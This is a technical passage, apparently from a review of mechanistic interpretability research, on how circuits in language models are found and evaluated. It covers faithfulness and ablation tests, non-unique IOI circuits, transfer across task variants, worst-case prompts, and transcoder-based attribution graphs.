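Removing a circuit can break a behaviour just because the circuit contains something that every task needs. One control is to remove the same number of random edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, reports a median accuracy on IOI of 0.52 after removing the circuit and 0.98 after removing random edges. In seven cases the circuit was small enough to test every subset, and in five of those it wasn't minimal, because a smaller subset was also faithful.

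Breaking a behaviour usually takes fewer edges than reproducing it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent whether something is alive. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested, but the circuits that could do the task without the rest of the model were often large. Breaking a behaviour by corrupting a circuit therefore can't show that the circuit would work as a substitute for the full model.

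Random edges are a weak control if the circuit consists of parts that many tasks share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the damage done to other tasks, which gives the specificity score in their comparison of JuntaLearner with other methods:

min(1, damage to the task) − average of max(0, damage to each other task)

Damage to a task is 1 if removing the circuit has the same effect as corrupting every head. Suppose removing a circuit causes damage of 1.3 to its own task and 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4 to four others. The damage to its own task is capped at 1. The −0.4 counts as 0, so that an improvement on one task can't offset harm to another, and the average damage to the other four tasks is 0.3. The score is the difference, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

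On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG with signed scores matched the strongest methods on damage for four of the five tasks, but its specificity was negative for three, meaning that removing those circuits hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the task they were meant for. The same heads repeatedly ranked near the top for different tasks.

### Tests of six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six known circuits through three strict statistical tests:

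- **Equivalence:** they compare the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. Each should beat the other about half the time, within ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** they remove the circuit and compare the remaining model's scores with the full model's. The two sets of scores should be statistically unrelated.
- **Minimality:** they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges, which shows how much a presumably useless edge matters. Every edge in the original circuit should matter more than nearly all of these.

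| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating a sequence (induction), small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from an ordinary pretrained language model failed every test, but the tests are harsh. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that Shi and colleagues found no significant difference or relation, and they did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

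The circuits did better on easier tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the other edges. But for IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more harm than replacing all the model's activations. This is one reason Shi and colleagues don't accept removal alone as a measure of a circuit's quality. They could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

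People had traced these circuits by hand, and the results left open whether a better search would find the right circuit. Later studies have questioned whether a behaviour has a single right circuit.

### From a faithful circuit to "the" mechanism

Reading a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour takes an argument with three premises:

1. The behaviour has a mechanism, meaning one process inside the model that produces it.
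2. That mechanism is a subgraph, a particular set of nodes and edges.
3. A small subgraph that reproduces the behaviour is that mechanism.

A behaviour might have no single mechanism if the model handles different prompts in different ways. The mechanism might also not be a subgraph if it is an algorithm that several sets of edges could carry out. Both possibilities are hard to test directly. It is easier to test whether a small faithful subgraph must be the mechanism, because finding two such subgraphs with few edges in common would show that they can't both be the only mechanism.

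In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for such pairs. They believe most circuit research assumes that each behaviour has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, citing Wang and colleagues among others. This is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who introduced completeness because a circuit can be faithful while containing only part of what the model uses.

The definition of non-uniqueness uses a tolerance, ε. A circuit is ε-faithful if its accuracy is no more than ε below the full model's. A model has non-unique circuits for a task if two different circuits are both ε-faithful. This condition is trivial to meet, because adding a useless edge to one faithful circuit produces another. The strong version also requires the two circuits to have low overlap, meaning that the number of edges they share, divided by the number of edges in at least one of them, is far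 below 1.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

To find pairs of circuits with little overlap, Chen, Jin and colleagues ran DiscoGP, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero, then ran it again with an extra penalty on every edge in the first circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both of which chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

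Pairs of circuits for eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and Python documentation, overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91.3% and 100%. This is strong evidence against the premise that a small faithful subgraph is the mechanism.

This result is weaker evidence that each circuit is a full mechanism of its own. When the researchers removed the first IOI circuit, the rest of the model fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the other edges left in the model interfere with the second circuit. In both cases, the two circuits are not independent, unlike the branches of an OR gate. Each circuit passes the weak test of completeness, because removing all of it destroys the behaviour, but the study doesn't report Wang and colleagues' stricter test.

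The shared edges also look more important when there are more circuits to compare. Over 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits had 929 edges on average and used 7,382 different edges in total. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, but 20 random circuits of that size would almost never have even one edge in common. With those 11 edges alone, the model got more than 90% of IOI prompts right. Both results weigh against the conclusion of Chen, Jin and colleagues, who take the small overlap as a sign that there is no common core.

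An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found three that together reach 86.7%. They run from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the right name's score in the full model. It probably succeeds here because its query and key inputs are zero, so it attends equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, without any of the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found to control the model's choice.

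Removing any one of the three edges left the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Only separate searches for each order of the names found good circuits without these edges. So GPT-2 small has many circuits for IOI, but they are not arbitrary.

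The search objective also affects the overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starts, comparing a loss that rewards only the right answer with the usual KL divergence over all tokens. On IOI, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 with the right-answer loss and 0.340 with KL divergence. More subgraphs can produce the right one of two names than can match the model's probability for every token.

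The paper's experiments are better evidence that low-overlap circuits exist than its proof is. The main theorem assumes two sets of edges that overlap little and contribute almost equally to the output, then shows that both are faithful if the edges' effects are additive.

### New prompts from the same task

Circuits for the same behaviour can differ even when nobody tries to make them different. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on their copying task three times for each of several word groups, drawing new words from the group each time. The average overlap between circuits from the same group fell from 0.80 in Pythia-70M to 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B. At 0.39, two circuits of equal size share a little over half of their edges. Removing the circuit cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the others, so different circuits can pass the same removal test.

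Some of this variation comes from errors in the scores. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each. They compared EAP-IG with their own method, CEAP. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step and adds up the results, while EAP-IG multiplies the total change by an average gradient. In the earlier example where *a* = 3*t*² and the metric is min(*a*, 1), CEAP gives the true effect of 1 with enough steps, but EAP-IG gives 1.73.

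Across three tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful. Better scores can thus make a search more repeatable, but a method can return the same circuit every time even when other circuits work equally well.

### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how consistent circuits are within a task and how much they differ between tasks. It used six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It ranked nodes by EAP-IG score for each of 1,000 prompts, and defined the task's circuit as the nodes in the top 10% for at least half the prompts.

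When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks. A median of 88.6% of the nodes chosen for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit, but zeroing that circuit lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. When the nodes were single MLP neurons, the circuits were specific but inconsistent. Removing a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit, but the median share of reused nodes was only 3.9%.

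The whole-component circuits are so alike because they consist largely of the same MLP layers, which made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Disabling MLP layers is likely to harm performance on almost any task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues considered only attention heads, replaced their activations with corrupted ones, and found much more specific circuits. Li and Subramani's result therefore applies to whole-component circuits that include MLP layers, not to all circuits.

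Their comparison of two search methods is harder to explain away. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. They repeated the search with relevance patching, which replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

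### How the comparison rule changes the answer

The measured overlap between circuits can depend on details that few readers would notice. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For example, to prove "*p* and *q*" from separate proofs of *p* and *q*, the model must output the command that joins them. Because Sheng and Fu generated the problems from fixed rules, they could change the extraction and comparison methods while keeping the task the same.

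One study compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. It counted the selected connections for each attention head and took the ten heads with the highest counts in each model. The overlap was 0.666, which corresponds to eight heads out of ten in common. However, many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. With the same circuits and counts but ties broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

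When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. A high overlap can be just as uninformative. Repeated searches on one model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.

Conclusions about circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the share of the model their circuits used. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search for a compact circuit. In larger circuits, it also stayed the same whether they treated each head's query and key as one node or two. Someone who needs to know roughly how large a substitute must be can rely on such results more than on a list of its heads.

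### One mechanism in several subgraphs

Bayat Makou and colleagues respond to the evidence that circuits are not unique by suggesting that different subgraphs may carry out the same computation. They grouped words by frequency, from rare to common, and found that circuits for different groups overlapped slightly less than circuits found repeatedly for the same group. This seemed to suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

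Further tests suggested otherwise. Adding the edges found in only one group's circuits to the edges shared by all groups improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on that one group. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. The same tests detected this difference.

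On this reply, a behaviour still has one mechanism, but the mechanism is not a particular set of edges. The reply is convincing for the copying circuits, which share a large core and work on each other's prompts. It is less convincing for the pairs in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, because giving the same answers on the same prompts doesn't show that two circuits compute them the same way. The three-edge circuit is probably a counterexample.

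### Choosing among several circuits

Non-uniqueness mostly helps someone who wants only a working substitute. They can use whichever faithful circuit needs the least computation, because it doesn't have to be the model's own mechanism. A search could penalise components that need a lot of computation, just as Chen, Jin and colleagues penalise edges already in use. Completeness is unnecessary if only the outputs matter, since one branch of an OR gate produces the same answer as two. Minimality matters more, because every useless part adds computation.

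However, faithfulness is a poor guide to how a circuit will behave in other respects. Altering the S-inhibition heads changes the full model's answer, but it would probably not change the answer of a circuit that counts names, because that circuit doesn't contain them. Anyone who needs the substitute to react to interventions has to test those reactions on the particular circuit, and completeness then matters again. Matching the full distribution of outputs during the search should rule out some shortcuts. Repeating the search on fresh prompts and keeping the edges selected in most runs can also help, and raised accuracy by about five percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments.

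## Whether a circuit holds on other inputs

Researchers usually test a circuit on prompts built from the same templates they used to find it. These tests don't show how the circuit behaves on the rarest and worst-case prompts from those templates, on the same task in another form, or on other tasks. Circuits can fail in all three cases, but how often depends heavily on what changes.

### The worst prompts within a task

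A circuit that matches the full model well on average can still fail badly on rare inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three hand-traced circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, and one that completes Python documentation in a four-layer transformer. For each circuit, they drew a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and recorded the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's.

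They did this once with "matched" pairs and once with "mixed" pairs. In a matched pair, the corrupted prompt kept the rest of the clean prompt, such as the place and object in an IOI sentence. In a mixed pair, the corrupted prompt could be any from the same task.

| Circuit | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Worst, matched | Mean, mixed | Worst, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
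| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the full model gives a name a probability of 1, a divergence of 7 means that the circuit gives that name a probability below one in a thousand.

The IOI prompts on which the circuit matches the full model worst look ordinary. One is about Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with great confidence. In all ten of the worst matched examples that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso print, the circuit predicts the giver's name. The template puts the repeated name second, and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit does worse with that order.

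The mixed results are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this test by pointing out that Wang and colleagues' explanation gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But the corrupted activations also carry context from another sentence. In the worst pair, the clean prompt is about Tiffany and Sean, while in the corrupted one, Daniel gives a drink after Samuel and Adam went to the garden. The circuit predicts "them", a natural ending for the corrupted sentence. The test therefore partly measures how well the circuit resists a misleading context, which nobody designed the circuit to do.

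The IOI circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. This is a guess, since the dataset has only eight objects and the worst pair involves a basketball. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in the ten cases where it matched the full model worst, the years it assigned the highest probabilities were all permissible answers.

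The paper also calculates how many prompts such a test needs. If 59 prompts are drawn at random, the chance that all 59 divergences fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the largest divergence is an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence. Testing for rarer failures requires far more prompts. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence, the paper's method requires 31,236.

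### Other forms of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the form of the task, writing 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated list of words, and "entity binding" (recalling which object is in which box). For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from that variant and from related ones. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to a related variant if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

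Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For IOI, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. The table gives faithfulness for some of the IOI variants in GPT-2 small. In the letter variant, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names.

| Circuit found on | Repeated name second | Repeated name first | Letters | Passive | Three people |
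|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name second | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Repeated name first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On three of these five variants, a circuit from a different variant scored higher than the variant's own circuit. On passive sentences, the circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.52, while the one found on sentences with the repeated name first scored 0.85. Rai and colleagues suggest that when a circuit transfers in only one direction, either one mechanism includes the other or the two partly overlap. The table suggests that EAP-IG may simply find better circuits from some sets of prompts than from others.

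Some changes to the prompt had little effect on circuits in the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B's circuits scored between 0.85 and 1.02 regardless of which name came first or whether the sentence was active or passive. Adding a third person mattered more. The two-person circuit scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on both kinds. Entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar asymmetry. The circuit for recalling the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth scored 0.93 on those questions and also worked on questions about the first. Someone who wants a circuit to work on a wide range of inputs should therefore compare several sets of search prompts, including harder ones.

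Circuits found on prompts with names failed on prompts with letters, and vice versa, in all three models, though the losses varied from 0.08 to 0.27. The letter prompts end in "Person", so the model could use what followed that word earlier, which isn't possible with ordinary names. This may be why the circuits differ, but the study doesn't test it.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. Their copying circuits for rare and common words differed but worked on each other's prompts. To vary only how common the words were, they used only lowercase words, gave each frequency group the same distribution of word lengths, and ran ACDC with one threshold for every group within a model. Swapping internal activations between groups indicated that the model represents rare and common words interchangeably for this task, even though the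 circuits for rare words were consistently larger, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a special mechanism.

A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern. The tests could have missed an advantage of about one to three percentage points for a group's own edges, and they did not cover specialisation at single positions in the text or in features within a component.

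In both studies, shared edges were a poor guide to shared function. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, so overlap alone could hardly distinguish these two groups. The median for pairs that failed in both directions was 0.45.

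Bayat Makou and colleagues find no reliable evidence that a task has more than one mechanism in their setting, while Rai and colleagues treat failure to transfer in both directions as evidence of two. Most of this disagreement comes from what each team varied. Rai and colleagues' list-continuation task is the closest to the copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. A circuit seems likely to hold when common words are replaced with rare ones, but less likely to hold when the model has to keep track of something different.

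Transfer results also depend on how the circuit is tested. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected, so they test a much larger circuit than the one the search returned. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Stability as a sign of generalisation

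If a model uses different edges for different versions of a task, this might also show where the model itself will fail. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tests this idea without choosing a circuit. Sun scores every edge by the effect of ablating it, ranks the edges for each version of the task, and measures the rank correlation between versions. A correlation of 1 means the edges have the same order of importance in both.

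Sun compared 64 versions of the addition task in Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the versions fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number were in separate families, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

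The second case study tested phi-1.5 on true-or-false expressions. Adding brackets to an expression whose only operator is "not" doesn't change its value, but the important edges changed and accuracy fell by 40%. When the expressions also included "and", adding brackets again changed the important edges, but accuracy stayed about the same. Sun counts this second result as a success because brackets can change the value of such expressions, so a good model should process them differently.

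This makes stability hard to use as a predictor. A low correlation is a bad sign for one kind of expression and a good sign for another, so the researcher has to know which to expect. The evidence is also correlational, and the copying circuits show that edges can change while the computation stays the same. Stability is more useful for suggesting which versions of a task to test than for replacing those tests.

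### Grouping prompts before the search

Most methods average each edge's score over all the prompts, so an edge that matters a great deal for a few of them can drop out. Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first and finding a circuit for each group. Their method, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Compute EAP-IG scores for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
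3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The method separated different tasks perfectly, without labels. Within a task, it worked best on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For these pairs, it put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant. The resulting circuits also clearly divided the variants between them in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed some division in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

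Within tasks, Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic rule made too many. Running these circuits in place of the model would also require choosing a circuit for each new prompt, and there is not yet an established way to do that.

### A circuit for one prompt

Query circuits take this idea to its limit. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the edges that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, such as one multiple-choice exam question. Because the denominator of ordinary faithfulness can be close to zero on a single prompt, they replace it with

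1 − min(|*b* − *m*| / |*b* − *b′*|, 1)

where *b* and *b′* are again the full model's clean and corrupted scores and *m* is the circuit's. This measure stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshoot as much as undershoot. On one marketing question, *b* was −0.04, *b′* was −0.16 and *m* was 0.10. Ordinary faithfulness was about 2.2, but the new measure gives 0 because the circuit missed the model's score by more than the whole gap.

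Edge scores from one prompt are noisy, so Wu and Barez also compute scores for nine paraphrases. They build ten circuits, test each on the original prompt, and keep the best. On exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, averaged 0.6. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same average. Averaging the edge scores over the paraphrases did not help.

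Choosing the best of ten circuits by its score on the same prompt will raise that score even if the differences between circuits are luck. Two results suggest that the differences are not all luck. For one IOI prompt, the task-wide circuit and all ten query circuits had 500 edges each and shared 66. Wu and Barez also used circuits to find gender-related features in GPT-2 small and switched those features off. On 32 prompts with a strong gender bias, switching off features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for features from the worst.

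A query circuit can show which connections contributed to the model's answer to one prompt, but it isn't meant to describe the model's behavior on other prompts. Finding the circuit already requires the full model's answer to that prompt, so using the circuit as a substitute saves no computation. It could save computation only if someone reused it on many similar inputs, and whether it works on those inputs would need a separate test.

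### From one task to another

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, by Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then tests every circuit on every task. The circuits usually keep 2.5% of the edges. When a circuit is tested on a new task, only the choice of edges carries over, and the clean and corrupted activations come from the new task.

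How similar two circuits were depended more on the task than on the prompt's appearance. Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" had relatively high overlap and similar patterns of transfer. Circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out in words were much less alike, even though both tasks start from the same expression. Circuits for language tasks, such as subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she", formed another group. Two tasks did not share a working circuit even though they were chosen for their similar structure. One was finding which part of an expression to calculate first, and the other was finding the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence.

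One exception was the Llama-3.1-8B circuit for spelling out expressions, which could also calculate them reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues think that spelling needs fewer than 2.5% of the edges, which leaves room in the circuit for others that happen to help with arithmetic. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits transferred less well to other tasks when the team kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 on spelling. A large circuit may therefore work on other tasks because it includes edges that its own task doesn't need.

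Most of the transfer scores are ratios to the score of the target task's own circuit, so if that circuit is weak, every other circuit looks good. The tests also cover only the first token of each answer.

Rai and colleagues give some absolute figures for a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. Each of these circuits has 5% of the model's edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
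|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A circuit found using only addition prompts or only entity-binding prompts fails on the other task, but one found using a mix of both handles both tasks and is no larger. Rai and colleagues treat this as a warning that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms that a reader would mistake for one. The result is also encouraging for anyone who wants to use a circuit in place of the full model, since covering more tasks may only require more varied prompts. Mixing prompts doesn't always work, though. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

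### When an optimiser chooses the inputs

All these tests use inputs chosen without regard to the circuit's errors. An optimiser that uses the circuit in place of the full model, for example to search for adversarial prompts, chooses inputs by the circuit's output, so it will tend to find inputs on which the circuit's errors improve the score it is optimising.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and the full model's loss on them ranges from 0 to 3. The circuit gives the correct loss on 990 of them and overstates it by 5 on the other ten, so its average error is 0.05. But a search for the input with the highest circuit loss will always return one of those ten, where the circuit's loss is at least 5 and the true loss may be close to 0. A test on 59 random prompts would probably miss all ten. The guarantee about the 95th percentile would still be correct, because it covers only prompts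 drawn at random, not those selected by a search.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso raise a similar worry about editing a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training. The model in training could find situations in which the edits fail. They present this as speculation, but their IOI results show that a circuit can have bad failures on ordinary sentences, before any optimiser has looked for them.

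An optimiser can also produce inputs outside the task on which the circuit was found. A search that adjusts embeddings directly can reach inputs that correspond to no text, so no set of test prompts will include them. Even a search over real words may produce sentences unlike any template. The relevant test is therefore to compare the circuit with the full model on a sample of the inputs the optimiser reaches, as the search proceeds. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest including worst-case scores in the circuit search, which might prevent some failures, but they leave testing this to future work.

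## Models altered or replaced to make circuits smaller

A circuit search can only choose among the units a model already has, and most of these are used for many purposes. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and if a circuit is made of whole components, including the layer means including all of them, even if only a few matter for the task. Using single neurons as nodes helps, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Different tasks then share many of the same neurons, and the circuit for any one task stays large.

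Researchers have tried to make circuits smaller by changing the model. Some train sparser components to imitate the originals and trace circuits through those. Others train a new model in which most weights are zero, or adjust an existing model's weights so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. These methods produce smaller circuits, but a circuit found in a changed model may not describe the original.

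### Features and transcoders

The features in Hanna and Mueller's garden-path circuits come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its encoder computes a value for each feature, and most of these values are zero on any given token. Its decoder multiplies each feature's fixed vector by the feature's value and adds up the results. Training penalises the autoencoder for reproducing the activation inaccurately and for using many features at once.

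An autoencoder describes the activation at only one point, so tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it still requires going through the layer's neurons. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, so it can run in the layer's place.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version for whole models at the AI company Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer *l* is

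*ŷₗ* = Σ *Dₖ→ₗ aₖ*, summed over *k* = 1, …, *l*

where *aₖ* lists the feature values at layer *k* and *Dₖ→ₗ* holds the vectors those features write to layer *l*.

A replacement model uses these predictions instead of every MLP output and keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still reports about 50% for full replacement. Errors build up because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

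### Attribution graphs

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor substitute, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and the scaling factors from its normalising steps.
2. Run the replacement model with these values frozen.
3. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

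The error terms guarantee that the corrected version's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, whatever the features are. The match is therefore no evidence that the two work in the same way.

With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature affects later features linearly. An attribution graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. Each edge is the source node's activation times a fixed weight. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a later feature, it adds 0.6 to the later feature's input. If another feature adds 0.5 and an error term adds −0.2, the total is 0.9, and the later feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

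One example prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote words with the right letter in the right place. These features feed into another feature that promotes "DAG" itself.

When attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that caused the model to attend there. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as essentially useless in many such cases. IOI would probably be one of them, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

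The graph also leaves the error terms unexplained, and two scores measure how much depends on them. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the input tokens entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs come mostly from features. It is unrelated to completeness as Wang and colleagues define it. In one example graph, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 with cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

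Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the corrected replacement model responds to interventions as the original does by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. In later layers, the sizes of the effects diverged badly, and more so with larger transcoders. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation causes this divergence. Predictions for single pairs of features were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of removing it from the original model.

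Even a perfect reconstruction could leave out part of the mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show a chain of Copenhagen features, which activate a Denmark feature that then reinforces them. The cross-layer transcoder merges the Copenhagen features into features at layer 1 that write directly to all later layers. If the original model has such a chain, cutting it midway would change the model's later activations, but the merged graph omits the intermediate steps where the cut would be made.

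### A failure in GPT-2 and a success in Gemma

David Udell and collaborators tried to explain single predictions of GPT-2 small with ordinary sparse autoencoders, using the method of Samuel Marks and colleagues. They scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and drew edges in a similar way. They looked at the highest-scoring feature for each of five prompts. Only two of these features clearly predicted the model's next token. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The features feeding into these two did not help explain the predictions, because most had no clear meaning and the rest promoted casual exclamations.

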